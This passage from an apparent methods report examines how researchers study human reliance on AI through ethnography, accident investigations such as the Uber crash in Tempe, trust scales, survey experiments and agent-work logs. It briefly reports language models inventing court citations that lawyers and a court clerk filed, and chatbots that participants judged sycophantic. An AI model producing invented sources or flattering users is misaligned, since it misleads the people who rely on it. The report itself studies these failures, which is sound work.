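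### Surgeons who never got to practise

The Polish colonoscopy study tested whether experienced doctors lose skill when they use AI. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane studied how trainees fail to gain skill when surgeons operate with robots. These robots are not AI systems, since a surgeon controls every movement from a console, but they changed how surgeons and trainees shared the work, as AI can.

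Beane spent two years comparing robotic with traditional open surgery at five hospitals. In open surgery, trainees learned by taking on more of each operation as they improved. The robot let one surgeon do most of the operation alone, so trainees often had little to do but watch. In an article from UC Santa Barbara, Beane estimates that they got "ten to twenty times less practice".

A minority of trainees still became good at robotic surgery, in ways their profession discouraged. They specialised early, rehearsed away from the operating theatre and took on difficult work with little supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning". Hospitals could cite these trainees as evidence that the official training worked, even though they had succeeded by bypassing it.

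Before-and-after tests of experienced staff can't detect whether trainees are failing to learn a skill, because trainees have no earlier skill to lose. Patient outcomes may not reveal the problem for years either, as long as senior surgeons are still operating. Beane's observations suggest that measuring how many minutes of each operation a trainee spends in control could give an earlier warning. A radiology department could similarly count the scans each trainee reads without first seeing the AI's output.

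### From a field note to a number

Return to the radiologist who read 200 scans with her software. They disagreed on 60, and she switched to the software's answer on 36 of these. Suppose that an observer had been sitting beside her and wrote this note about one of them:

*16:40. Says "no clot". Opens AI result: clot flagged, right lung. "That's just movement." Phones a colleague, who has the patient's last scan open. They talk for two minutes. "OK, I'll call it." Accepts the flag.*

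The software's log would show only that she accepted the flag after a few minutes. The note suggests that her colleague, not the software, persuaded her. To find out how often this happens, the observer needs a definition that other people can apply, such as "between opening the AI's result and signing the report, the radiologist discusses the scan with another clinician". A remark about the scan counts, but a greeting doesn't.

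Two people then apply the definition separately to the notes on all 60 disputed scans. Suppose each finds 18 consultations, but they agree on only 15 of them. They also agree that 39 scans had none, so they agree on 54 of the 60 scans, or 90%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If each had picked 18 scans at random, they would have agreed on about 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa shows how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

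kappa = (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.76

This is reasonably good. They discuss the six scans they disagreed on, tighten the definition and agree on 18 consultations. They can now use the correct diagnoses from follow-up imaging to divide her record into two parts.

| | 18 scans with a consultation | 42 scans without one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software was right at first | Switches on 11 of 12 | Switches on 17 of 28 |
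| Only she was right at first | Holds firm on 5 of 6 | Holds firm on 7 of 14 |
| RAIR | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| RSR | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Right in the end | 16 (89%) | 24 (57%) |

On scans where she didn't consult a colleague, she could barely tell the software's right answers from its wrong ones. Her sensitivity (d′) was about 0.27 on those scans, compared with 0.78 on all 60. Much of her apparent skill at judging the software may have come from her colleagues.

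This matters at night, when nobody answers the phone. If she handled all 60 disputed scans as she handled the 42, she would get about 34 right instead of 40, and the pair's overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 77%, below that of the software alone. This estimate is rough because she chose which scans to ask about, and they may have been easier or harder than the rest.

The hospital can't put an observer beside every radiologist, so it looks for a substitute in its phone records. On the observed scans, these show a call during 12 of the 18 consultations, because the other six took place across a desk. They also show a call on three of the 42 scans without a consultation, when she was talking about something else. The records therefore detect 67% of consultations and give false alarms on 7% of the other scans. The hospital can correct for both:

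true rate = (recorded rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If another department's records show calls on 15% of disputed scans, the estimated consultation rate there is about 13%. The correction assumes its radiologists use the phone in the same way. If they all sit in one room and talk, the estimate will be much too low, and a short visit would reveal this.

### Objections and replies

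Critics object that ethnographers study too few places. The Urbanside study covered one hospital, and Beane observed only one make of robot, mostly in urology, as he acknowledges in Robohub's *Beyond safety is robotic surgery sustainable*. He chose urologists because they had the most experience with the robot. If even they were struggling to train newcomers, unfamiliarity with the technology was unlikely to be the only cause. He also interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other hospitals. Studying one site can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but measuring how common it is requires a survey or a count like the one above.

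The lack of a comparison is a harder problem. Nobody knows what the lung radiologists would have diagnosed without AI, except on the few occasions when it was out of service. Ethnographers can partly solve this problem by working inside a trial. In MASAI, for example, observers could have seen whether radiologists used the time they saved to study difficult mammograms, or whether they investigated the areas the software marked.

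Another objection is that the findings depend on interpretation. Lebovitz and colleagues saw a lack of engagement in the breast department, but a busy radiologist might call the same behavior sensible triage. A second coder helps with simple questions, such as whether a phone call took place, but two researchers with the same theory may both misread what a gesture meant. The best protection is to publish enough detail for readers to disagree with the interpretation. The Urbanside paper does this well, so a reader can accept its observations and still reject its comparison with automation.

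Finally, fieldwork is slow. The researchers watched radiologists at Urbanside in 2019 and published the study of the three departments in 2022. The tools stayed the same during the fieldwork because American rules did not allow an approved medical AI system to keep learning, but a chatbot can change several times in a year. The Urbanside tools also couldn't explain why they had marked a spot, whereas a language model will give a reason that may not be the real one. A radiologist who finds that reason convincing may stop going back to the scan.

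Observations about who phones whom, or who fears a supervisor's refusal, should remain valid when the software changes. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala's *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* describes breakdown and repair as constant in digital systems, which developers release unfinished and keep fixing. If so, people will keep inventing workarounds, and one long study will miss those invented after it ends. A hospital could bring an observer back for a week after each major update to check whether its indicators still measure what they did before.

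## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators work backwards from an accident, using logs, recordings, company documents and interviews. They can therefore study rare events, such as a death caused by a joint decision, that an observer who spends a few weeks in a hospital would probably miss.

### Reconstructing a failure

Investigators build a timeline that separates what the machine did from what it showed the person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) shows why this matters, using the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the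 warning returned. A record of only the aircraft's movements would make the pilots look merely incompetent.

Investigators also need to know what the organisation had come to treat as normal, and which safeguards were written down but not followed. For example, a hospital may require radiologists to read each scan before opening the AI's result, but they may skip this step if the queue is too long to allow time for it and nobody checks.

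In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. One example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Elish recounts, maintenance workers accidentally cut off the cooling water, a relief valve jammed open, and someone had left other valves closed after a test. No instrument showed the water level directly, and the operators wrongly inferred that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A radiologist's work is less tightly coupled, because she can phone a colleague before she signs a report. If a hospital sent the AI's results straight to the treating doctor, the coupling would be tighter.

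Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage as an ordinary risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Radiologists who skim scans that an AI has not flagged could come to accept that risk in the same way if a year passes without any apparent harm.

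Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over the system that failed. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Elish shows that news coverage of Three Mile Island and Flight 447 concentrated on human error. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses. Its technicians largely escaped blame, partly because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the overdoses. A few famous accidents can show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how often they occur.

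### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to prevent new ones rather than assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

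| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down, with no alert |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Kept looking down, with no alert |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later, still with no alert |
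| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |

The operator's lapse was serious. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver coming out of the last curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds. (This seems too strict, because it treats the car as if it kept its full speed while braking. At the braking rate the police estimated, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, so about 2.7 seconds would have been soon enough.)

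The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. But she started streaming television about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the trip. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and complacency from those trips may explain why she thought it was safe to watch.

The car's design made her lapse much more dangerous. Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It kept reclassifying a woman who was walking steadily across the road, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, so the company knew about the hazard and relied on the operators to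 handle it.

Uber had added the one-second suppression to prevent violent braking after false alarms. During that second, the car covered about 61 of the 73 feet between it and the woman. At its speed of 43 mph, the car needed about 68 feet to stop under full braking. If it had braked fully at once, it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at far less than the actual 39 mph.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test the car also stopped in time or slowed greatly. The radar conflict was solvable, since Uber changed its radar frequency after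 the crash and left Volvo's braking on.

The company's oversight was also weak. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection. A second person might have noticed the phone, though in Skitka's flight simulation a second crew member did not reduce errors. Uber also filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The ban on phones was in a policy booklet that operators did not individually sign.

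The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against operator complacency, the pedestrian's actions, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Elish notes that within days of the crash, the local police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

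The operator had working brakes and a clear view, so she fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well than the Air France pilots do. Her job fits it better, because Uber made her responsible for catching rare failures within seconds, and its software gave no warning until it was too late. Replacing her with a more conscientious operator would have lowered the risk, but that operator would still have had to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

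### Court filings with invented citations

One investigation can't show how common a kind of failure is, so researchers also collect reports of similar incidents. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of such incidents. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on content invented by AI, but also includes some where AI use was only alleged.

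Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated that the database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026, the count had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

Some of the errors come from officials. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal judge in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting how schools teach about diversity. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misquoted the law and attributed statements to people who did not exist. The district court acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have entered the record, but called the errors "clerical". On 22 October 2026, an appeals court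 threw out the judge's later preliminary injunction and reassigned the case.

The appeals court held the judge responsible, not the clerk, who would have taken the blame in a moral crumple zone. The published account leaves out who read the draft, what they checked and how it reached the public record, so a court trying to prevent a repeat would not know which step to fix.

People can also rely on AI without setting out to use it. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a guest post on an Irish blog, quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

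### What a count can't show

The number of cases depends on much more than how carefully people check AI output:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share of drafts with an invented citation × share of those that users miss × share of those that courts notice and write about

Only the third factor on the right measures a failure to check. In this invented example, the number of recorded cases triples even though people become twice as careful:

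| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 2%, or 20,000 | 1%, or 40,000 |
| Users miss the error | 10%, or 2,000 | 5%, or 2,000 |
| Courts record it | 20%, or 400 | 60%, or 1,200 |

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools, though current tools may do better. But the database can't be used to calculate how often people over-rely on AI, because nobody has counted the filings that people prepared with AI and checked properly, or the invented citations that no court noticed. It does show that the problem has persisted through three years of publicity and sanctions.

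The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64% of his entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. He warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Lawyers may use AI more often but have colleagues who catch its mistakes, or judges may scrutinise people without lawyers more closely. Lee also includes suspected and disputed cases, so not all 100 are confirmed AI errors.

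Some kinds of error are also easier to find than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented cases and 26% were misrepresentations of real ones. A judge's clerk can discover an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misrepresents it, so misrepresentations may be undercounted. Hicks (2026) warns in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* of AI arguments that quietly hurt the client, and a court may have no reason to mention those.

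### Hindsight and the missing near misses

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people told how an episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who were not told. Anyone who reads the Tempe timeline already knows that the object on the road is a woman and that the car will kill her. Before the crash, Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and none of the company's 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

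An investigator can guard against hindsight bias by checking whether the supposed cause was also present when nothing went wrong. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. At 45 mph, a car travels a third of a mile in that time. Nobody was crossing, so there was no crash and no report. The camera had recorded something like a near miss, but the NTSB appears to have been the first to look for it.

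Uber's records illustrate selective reporting too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, and kept records only of checks that found one. The 18 could therefore be nearly all the offenders or a small fraction of them.

Law firms lose similar information when a colleague deletes an invented citation before filing. A firm could log these catches and the number of drafts it checked, which would give it the denominator that court databases lack. It would have to avoid punishing people for reporting. A rise in reports would not necessarily mean more errors, since staff may just have become more willing to report them.

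### Chains that nobody thought to test

Laboratory experiments usually vary one or two conditions. At least seven were present in the Tempe crash: the software discarded its tracking history, it didn't account for people crossing there, it delayed braking, Volvo's system was off, the operator was alone, she was watching her phone, and nobody reviewed her recordings. Testing every combination of seven conditions would take 128 versions of an experiment, and before the crash an experimenter would have had little reason to pick these seven.

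An investigation can't establish that every link in the causal chain was necessary. There is good evidence that an attentive operator or Volvo's braking would have saved the woman or reduced the impact, because investigators could calculate or simulate the result. The evidence is much weaker that a second operator or a review of the recordings would have helped, because their effect depends on how people would have behaved. Evaluators can turn the whole chain into a test case and remove one link at a time.

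## Surveys, interviews and trust scales

People's accounts of what they did don't always match the logs, as the Tempe investigators found. Even honest accounts can be wrong, because few people keep track of how often they check something. But a hospital can use a questionnaire to learn things that no log contains, such as how sure its radiologists feel and whether the same worry comes up in every department.

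Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI advice, which the researchers had deliberately set above or below the prediction. Confidence fell afterwards, and it fell most among people who rejected the advice. A record of their answers alone would suggest that the advice had no effect on them. (Everyone received advice, so some of the fall may come from answering the same question twice.)

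Questionnaires have to separate similar concepts. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting a chatbot's answer, verifying it and relying on it, and say that researchers often conflate the three. A radiologist may doubt a flag raised by AI software, check it against last year's scan, and then follow it. If the only survey question is whether she trusts the software, her "no" could be mistaken for under-reliance even though she is using it well.

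### From a list of words to a trust score

Researchers usually measure an attitude by asking people to rate a set of statements, called a scale, and combining the ratings into a score. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) introduced one of the best-known trust scales. Earlier trust questionnaires were based on researchers' theories, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by "trust".

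The trust scale was developed in three studies. The first collected words that people associate with trust and distrust. In the second, other participants rated how closely the words related to trust between people, trust in machines and trust in general. In the third, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. A cluster analysis then used these judgements to sort similar words into 12 groups, and each group became one statement. Seven statements are favourable, for example that the system is reliable, and five are unfavourable, for example that the respondent is wary of it. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7.

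The next step in validating a scale is to check its reliability, meaning whether it gives consistent scores. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, with k items whose average correlation with each other is r, it is

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A researcher can raise Cronbach's alpha by adding items that are no better than the existing ones. If the average correlation between items is 0.4, alpha is 0.77 with five items and 0.89 with 12.

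A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure a single attitude. Suppose the seven favourable statements correlate at 0.5 with each other, as do the five unfavourable ones, but the two groups are uncorrelated. Alpha would still be 0.79, which many researchers would accept. Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many attitudes a scale measures. It identifies groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together.

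In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) found evidence that trust and distrust are distinct and can coexist. They had 1,485 people observe interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, using a chatbot and a self-driving car. Jian and colleagues had concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so that one score can cover both. But their participants were judging words, and two words can be opposites even if people hold both attitudes towards the same machine. The 2024 study also found that Jian's scale needed improvement and that a newer scale written for AI performed better.

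This affects how a hospital should read its scores. Suppose the radiologist gives all seven favourable statements a 6 because the software is usually right, and all five unfavourable ones a 6 because she has seen it fail on blurred scans. After the researcher reverses the unfavourable ratings, so that each 6 becomes a 2, her average is 4.3. A colleague who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout scores 4.0, which is nearly the same, even though he hasn't learned what she has about the software. Reporting trust and distrust separately would show the difference.

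*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts trust measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Researchers who pick a measure from such a guide instead of writing new questions can compare their results with earlier studies. They still have to check that the scale works for their system, since asking whether a machine is "deceptive" may have seemed odd to a plant operator in 2000 but is reasonable for a chatbot.

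### Whether a complacency score predicts complacency

A scale can be reliable and have a clear factor structure without predicting behavior. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) tried to measure people's general tendency to monitor automation too little. An existing scale was 25 years old, and ideas about complacency had changed since its publication.

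In one study, 475 people answered ten new questionnaire items online. Factor analysis split the items into two groups, one on attitudes to using automation to lighten a workload and the other on attitudes to monitoring it. The participants also said how they would behave in hypothetical situations where they could be complacent. People who valued monitoring more reported less complacency (r = −0.42). The monitoring items predicted these answers better than measures such as a general propensity to trust, while the workload items did not predict them.

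The workload items did not predict complacency, which is useful to know because wanting automation to save effort might seem an obvious warning sign. But participants reported both their attitudes and their hypothetical behaviour in the same questionnaire. Anyone who wanted to appear conscientious could do so in both sets of answers, which would inflate the correlation between them.

Even a real correlation of this size would be a poor basis for decisions about individuals. Suppose a hospital has 100 radiologists and sends the 20 with the most worrying scores for extra training. If the scale predicted monitoring with a correlation of 0.42, and both followed a normal curve, about eight of those 20 would be among the 20 who monitored least. Picking names at random would find four on average. The hospital would miss the other 12, and it might check their work less because they had passed.

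### Workers describing their own work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of tasks they had done with generative AI. For each, the workers said whether they had thought critically and rated how much effort this took compared with doing the task without AI. They also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

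Higher confidence in the AI was associated with less reported critical thinking, and higher self-confidence with more. The workers also said their thinking had shifted from producing material towards checking it, fitting it into their work and overseeing the task.

The survey covers more kinds of job than an ethnographer could visit, and it is much better evidence of how work with AI feels than of how much people think. It can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. A worker who asks a chatbot to shorten an email may be confident in the result and think little about it because the task is easy. The researchers also didn't observe anyone thinking. If an AI drafts a report in a minute, spending an hour checking it carefully might still feel like less effort than writing it did.

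Who runs a survey can affect its results as much as the questions do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Survey respondents reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. In interviews, engineers said they tended to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check. Some worried that using Claude would erode the skills they needed to supervise it, a concern Bainbridge raised about plant operators.

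The employees were rating their employer's product and their answers were not anonymous, which Anthropic acknowledged could have influenced them. This is a reason to discount the 50% figure more than the worries, which employees had little to gain from reporting. AI coding tools have improved greatly since August 2025, so the delegation figure is probably out of date.

People can misjudge their own productivity even when they have no reason to flatter anyone. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools from early that year. Afterwards, they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. The slowdown may not hold for newer tools, but the programmers' mistake gives reason to doubt survey answers about time saved.

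Larger surveys can show how attitudes and habits vary across a population. According to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, Gallup found in May 2026 that 15% of American workers used AI at work every day, up from 4% in 2023. The blog also describes a survey of 1,149 developers by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. Only 4% fully trusted AI-generated code to be correct, but 48% fully agreed that they always checked it before committing it to a project.

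Despite their low trust, only 48% of these developers said that they always check AI code. The other 52% may still check sometimes, because "always" is a strict standard and some of them may have agreed only partly. The 48% may also be too high, since developers know that they are supposed to check. Asking developers what they did to their last piece of AI code before committing it would reduce both problems.

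### Randomising the scenario

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary part of a scenario in a questionnaire, so they can estimate the effect of that part while still reaching thousands of people.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The study also varied how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested.

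People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The researchers randomised the adviser but not people's knowledge, so the groups may also have differed in age, education or self-confidence. A hospital therefore can't conclude from these results that a short introductory course on AI would make its staff more prone to automation bias. A course also might not have the same effect as years of interest in the subject.

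In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. They tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert when other information contradicts it. They did not find this in any of the experiments. This doesn't rule out over-reliance, because participants could have given too much weight to both advisers.

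The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants showed this tendency to a similar degree with both advisers. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants did not show it. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. If so, they may have become fairer at work, or only better at recognising what a questionnaire was testing.

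Survey experiments also fail when participants don't notice what the researchers varied. Hedrih, in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which some participants read a nutrition text with a note that ChatGPT had written it. The note made no significant difference to their ratings, but only about 42% of them reported that the text had named a source. If the note affects only those who notice it, then

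average effect = share who notice × effect on those who notice

If trust fell by half a point among people who noticed the label, the average would fall by only 0.21, which a study could easily miss. Researchers can't solve this by comparing people who noticed the label with people who didn't, because those who read carefully may differ in other ways. Before the main study, they should test whether people notice the label.

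### Disliking the adviser and following it anyway

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, compared people's preferences with their behaviour in experiments published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. The Ukrainian news site Racurs reports that more than 1,250 people took part. Participants first said whether they would rather get advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change their decision.

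HeadTopics' *投資の助言、「AIより人から聞きたい」が多数 でも「受け入れる度合い」は同じ*, a Japanese digest of the research, says the researchers measured the advice's influence by how much participants' final decisions differed from their first ones. Most participants disliked AI advice and preferred a human adviser, but both kinds of adviser influenced them equally. A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) appears to describe the first two experiments, in which 138 people played 32 rounds of the investment game and 578 people played 26 rounds.

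Attitudes towards AI can affect how far people follow its advice even when, on average, they follow AI and human advice equally. Suppose everyone moves 40% of the way towards human advice. If people who dislike AI move 30% of the way towards its advice, and an equal number who like it move 50%, the average is again 40%. Researchers therefore have to check whether, among the people who received AI advice, those who dislike AI moved less towards it. Racurs reports the researchers' view that people accept the AI's suggestions however much they trust it, which would rule out this pattern.

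Participants also couldn't avoid an AI that researchers assigned to them. Outside an experiment, someone who dislikes AI may never open it, so her attitude could affect whether she gets advice even if it doesn't affect how she uses it. But dislike doesn't seem to stop many people from using AI. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) cites Pew findings that half of American adults now use a chatbot, although more of them expect AI to affect them negatively than positively.

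Other experiments have also found a gap between how much people say they trust an adviser and how much the advice influences them. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. A developer who had only these ratings would have expected the chatbots to change what people gave, but donations did not differ between the groups.

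Attitudes to AI sometimes predict mistakes. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study in which people tried to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. Among those who received AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. There was no such link among those who received human guidance, so a general weakness at judging faces is an unlikely explanation. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) also found that self-reported trust was broadly consistent with how far people followed an AI's advice. These results fit the modest correlation between trust and reliance in the TAIGHA study, which is too weak to predict one person's behaviour but strong enough to appear in a group.

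Questions about imagined behaviour may exaggerate people's resistance to AI. The Conversation's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* describes a study that asked 3,600 Americans to imagine getting advice about the stock market. They were less likely to say they would follow it if AI was involved, whereas the London participants, who had money at stake, treated both kinds of advice alike. The studies differed in other ways, so imagining the decision may not have caused the aversion. Still, radiologists asked whether they would follow a wrong AI flag would probably give reassuring answers, which their hospital shouldn't accept as evidence of safety.

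### When to use a survey

Surveys are the right method for finding out what people think or how widespread a belief or practice is. Only the radiologists can say whether they feel able to challenge the software, or what they believe it can detect. If an ethnographer sees staff in one department open the AI's result before reading the scan, a questionnaire can quickly show whether staff elsewhere report doing the same. Interviews are better for finding out why they do it, and for identifying questions missing from the questionnaire.

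The result depends on who replies. Suppose a hospital group sends a questionnaire to 400 radiologists, and 80 of the 100 who answer say they always read the scan first. The true figure for all 400 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 300 who didn't answer do this, to 95%, if they all do. More replies from the same kind of enthusiast would hardly help. The group would do better to pick 100 radiologists at random and keep reminding them until nearly all have answered, without letting their managers see the answers.

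It can also check a sample of the answers against behaviour. Suppose 80% of all the radiologists say they read the scan first, and the group checks the viewing software's records for 40 of them, chosen at random. In this sample, 32 say they read the scan first, but the records support only 20 of them. The remaining eight say they don't. The best estimate for all the radiologists is then about 50%. That figure still only reflects whether they opened the scan first, and the hospital would have to show them some wrong flags to find out whether they catch them.

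## Records of people working with AI agents

A hospital's viewing software records little more than whether a radiologist opened the scan or the AI's result first. A programmer who works with an AI agent leaves a much longer record. She types a request, and the agent reads files, writes code, runs it and fixes what fails, often taking many steps before she looks at the result. The records can include her prompts, the actions she approved or interrupted, her edits and the time she spent reviewing each change. A researcher who also records the programmer's screen and keystrokes can see the work she did without the agent.

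### When there is no single answer to accept

Measures such as RAIR and the weight of advice require one piece of advice and one final answer. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to build a page where customers can reset a forgotten password. She dislikes the first version and asks for another, then keeps the second version's layout, rewrites two functions and leaves the rest alone. She has neither accepted nor rejected the agent's work as a whole. The agent also decided, without asking her, how long a reset link stays valid, so no record shows whether she agreed with that choice or didn't notice it.

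Two programmers can submit identical code after relying on an agent to very different degrees. One might hand over the whole task, while the other splits it into parts, asks the agent about a few of them and tests each answer. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to measure this difference by estimating how much work each person avoided.

### Counting the steps a person avoided

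The calculation starts with a recording of someone's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. A language model groups these into n steps, such as writing a function or reading the agent's plan. Another model picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each one with the steps an average person would have taken without it. The result is an imaginary workflow of m steps, and the score is the share of those steps that the person avoided:

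offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

For the password page, the count might look like this:

| Part of the work | Steps with the agent | Estimated steps without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, coding and testing that she did herself | 7 | 7 |
| Building the form | 1 | 6 |
| Finding the cause of an error | 1 | 4 |
| Writing automatic tests | 1 | 3 |
| Total | n = 10 | m = 20 |

Her score is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. If she had also run five checks of her own, her score would fall to 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4, even though the agent had done the same work.

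The weak point is m, because nobody observed the workflow without AI. For the same recording, the model might assume that she would have copied a form from an old project and replace the agent's three steps with six, which makes m 13 and the score 0.23. Or it might assume that she would have had to look everything up and replace them with 23 steps, which makes m 30 and the score 0.67. The model also estimates m for an average user, so an expert and a beginner who take the same steps get the same score, even if the beginner couldn't have built the page without the agent.

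Padmakumar and colleagues checked the imaginary steps in several ways. People rated more than 85% of a sample at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility, and the scores stayed stable when a different model generated the steps. But the score depends on the number of steps, and a list of plausible steps can still be twice as long as it should be. A stricter test would have people do the same tasks without AI and compare their step counts with the model's estimates.

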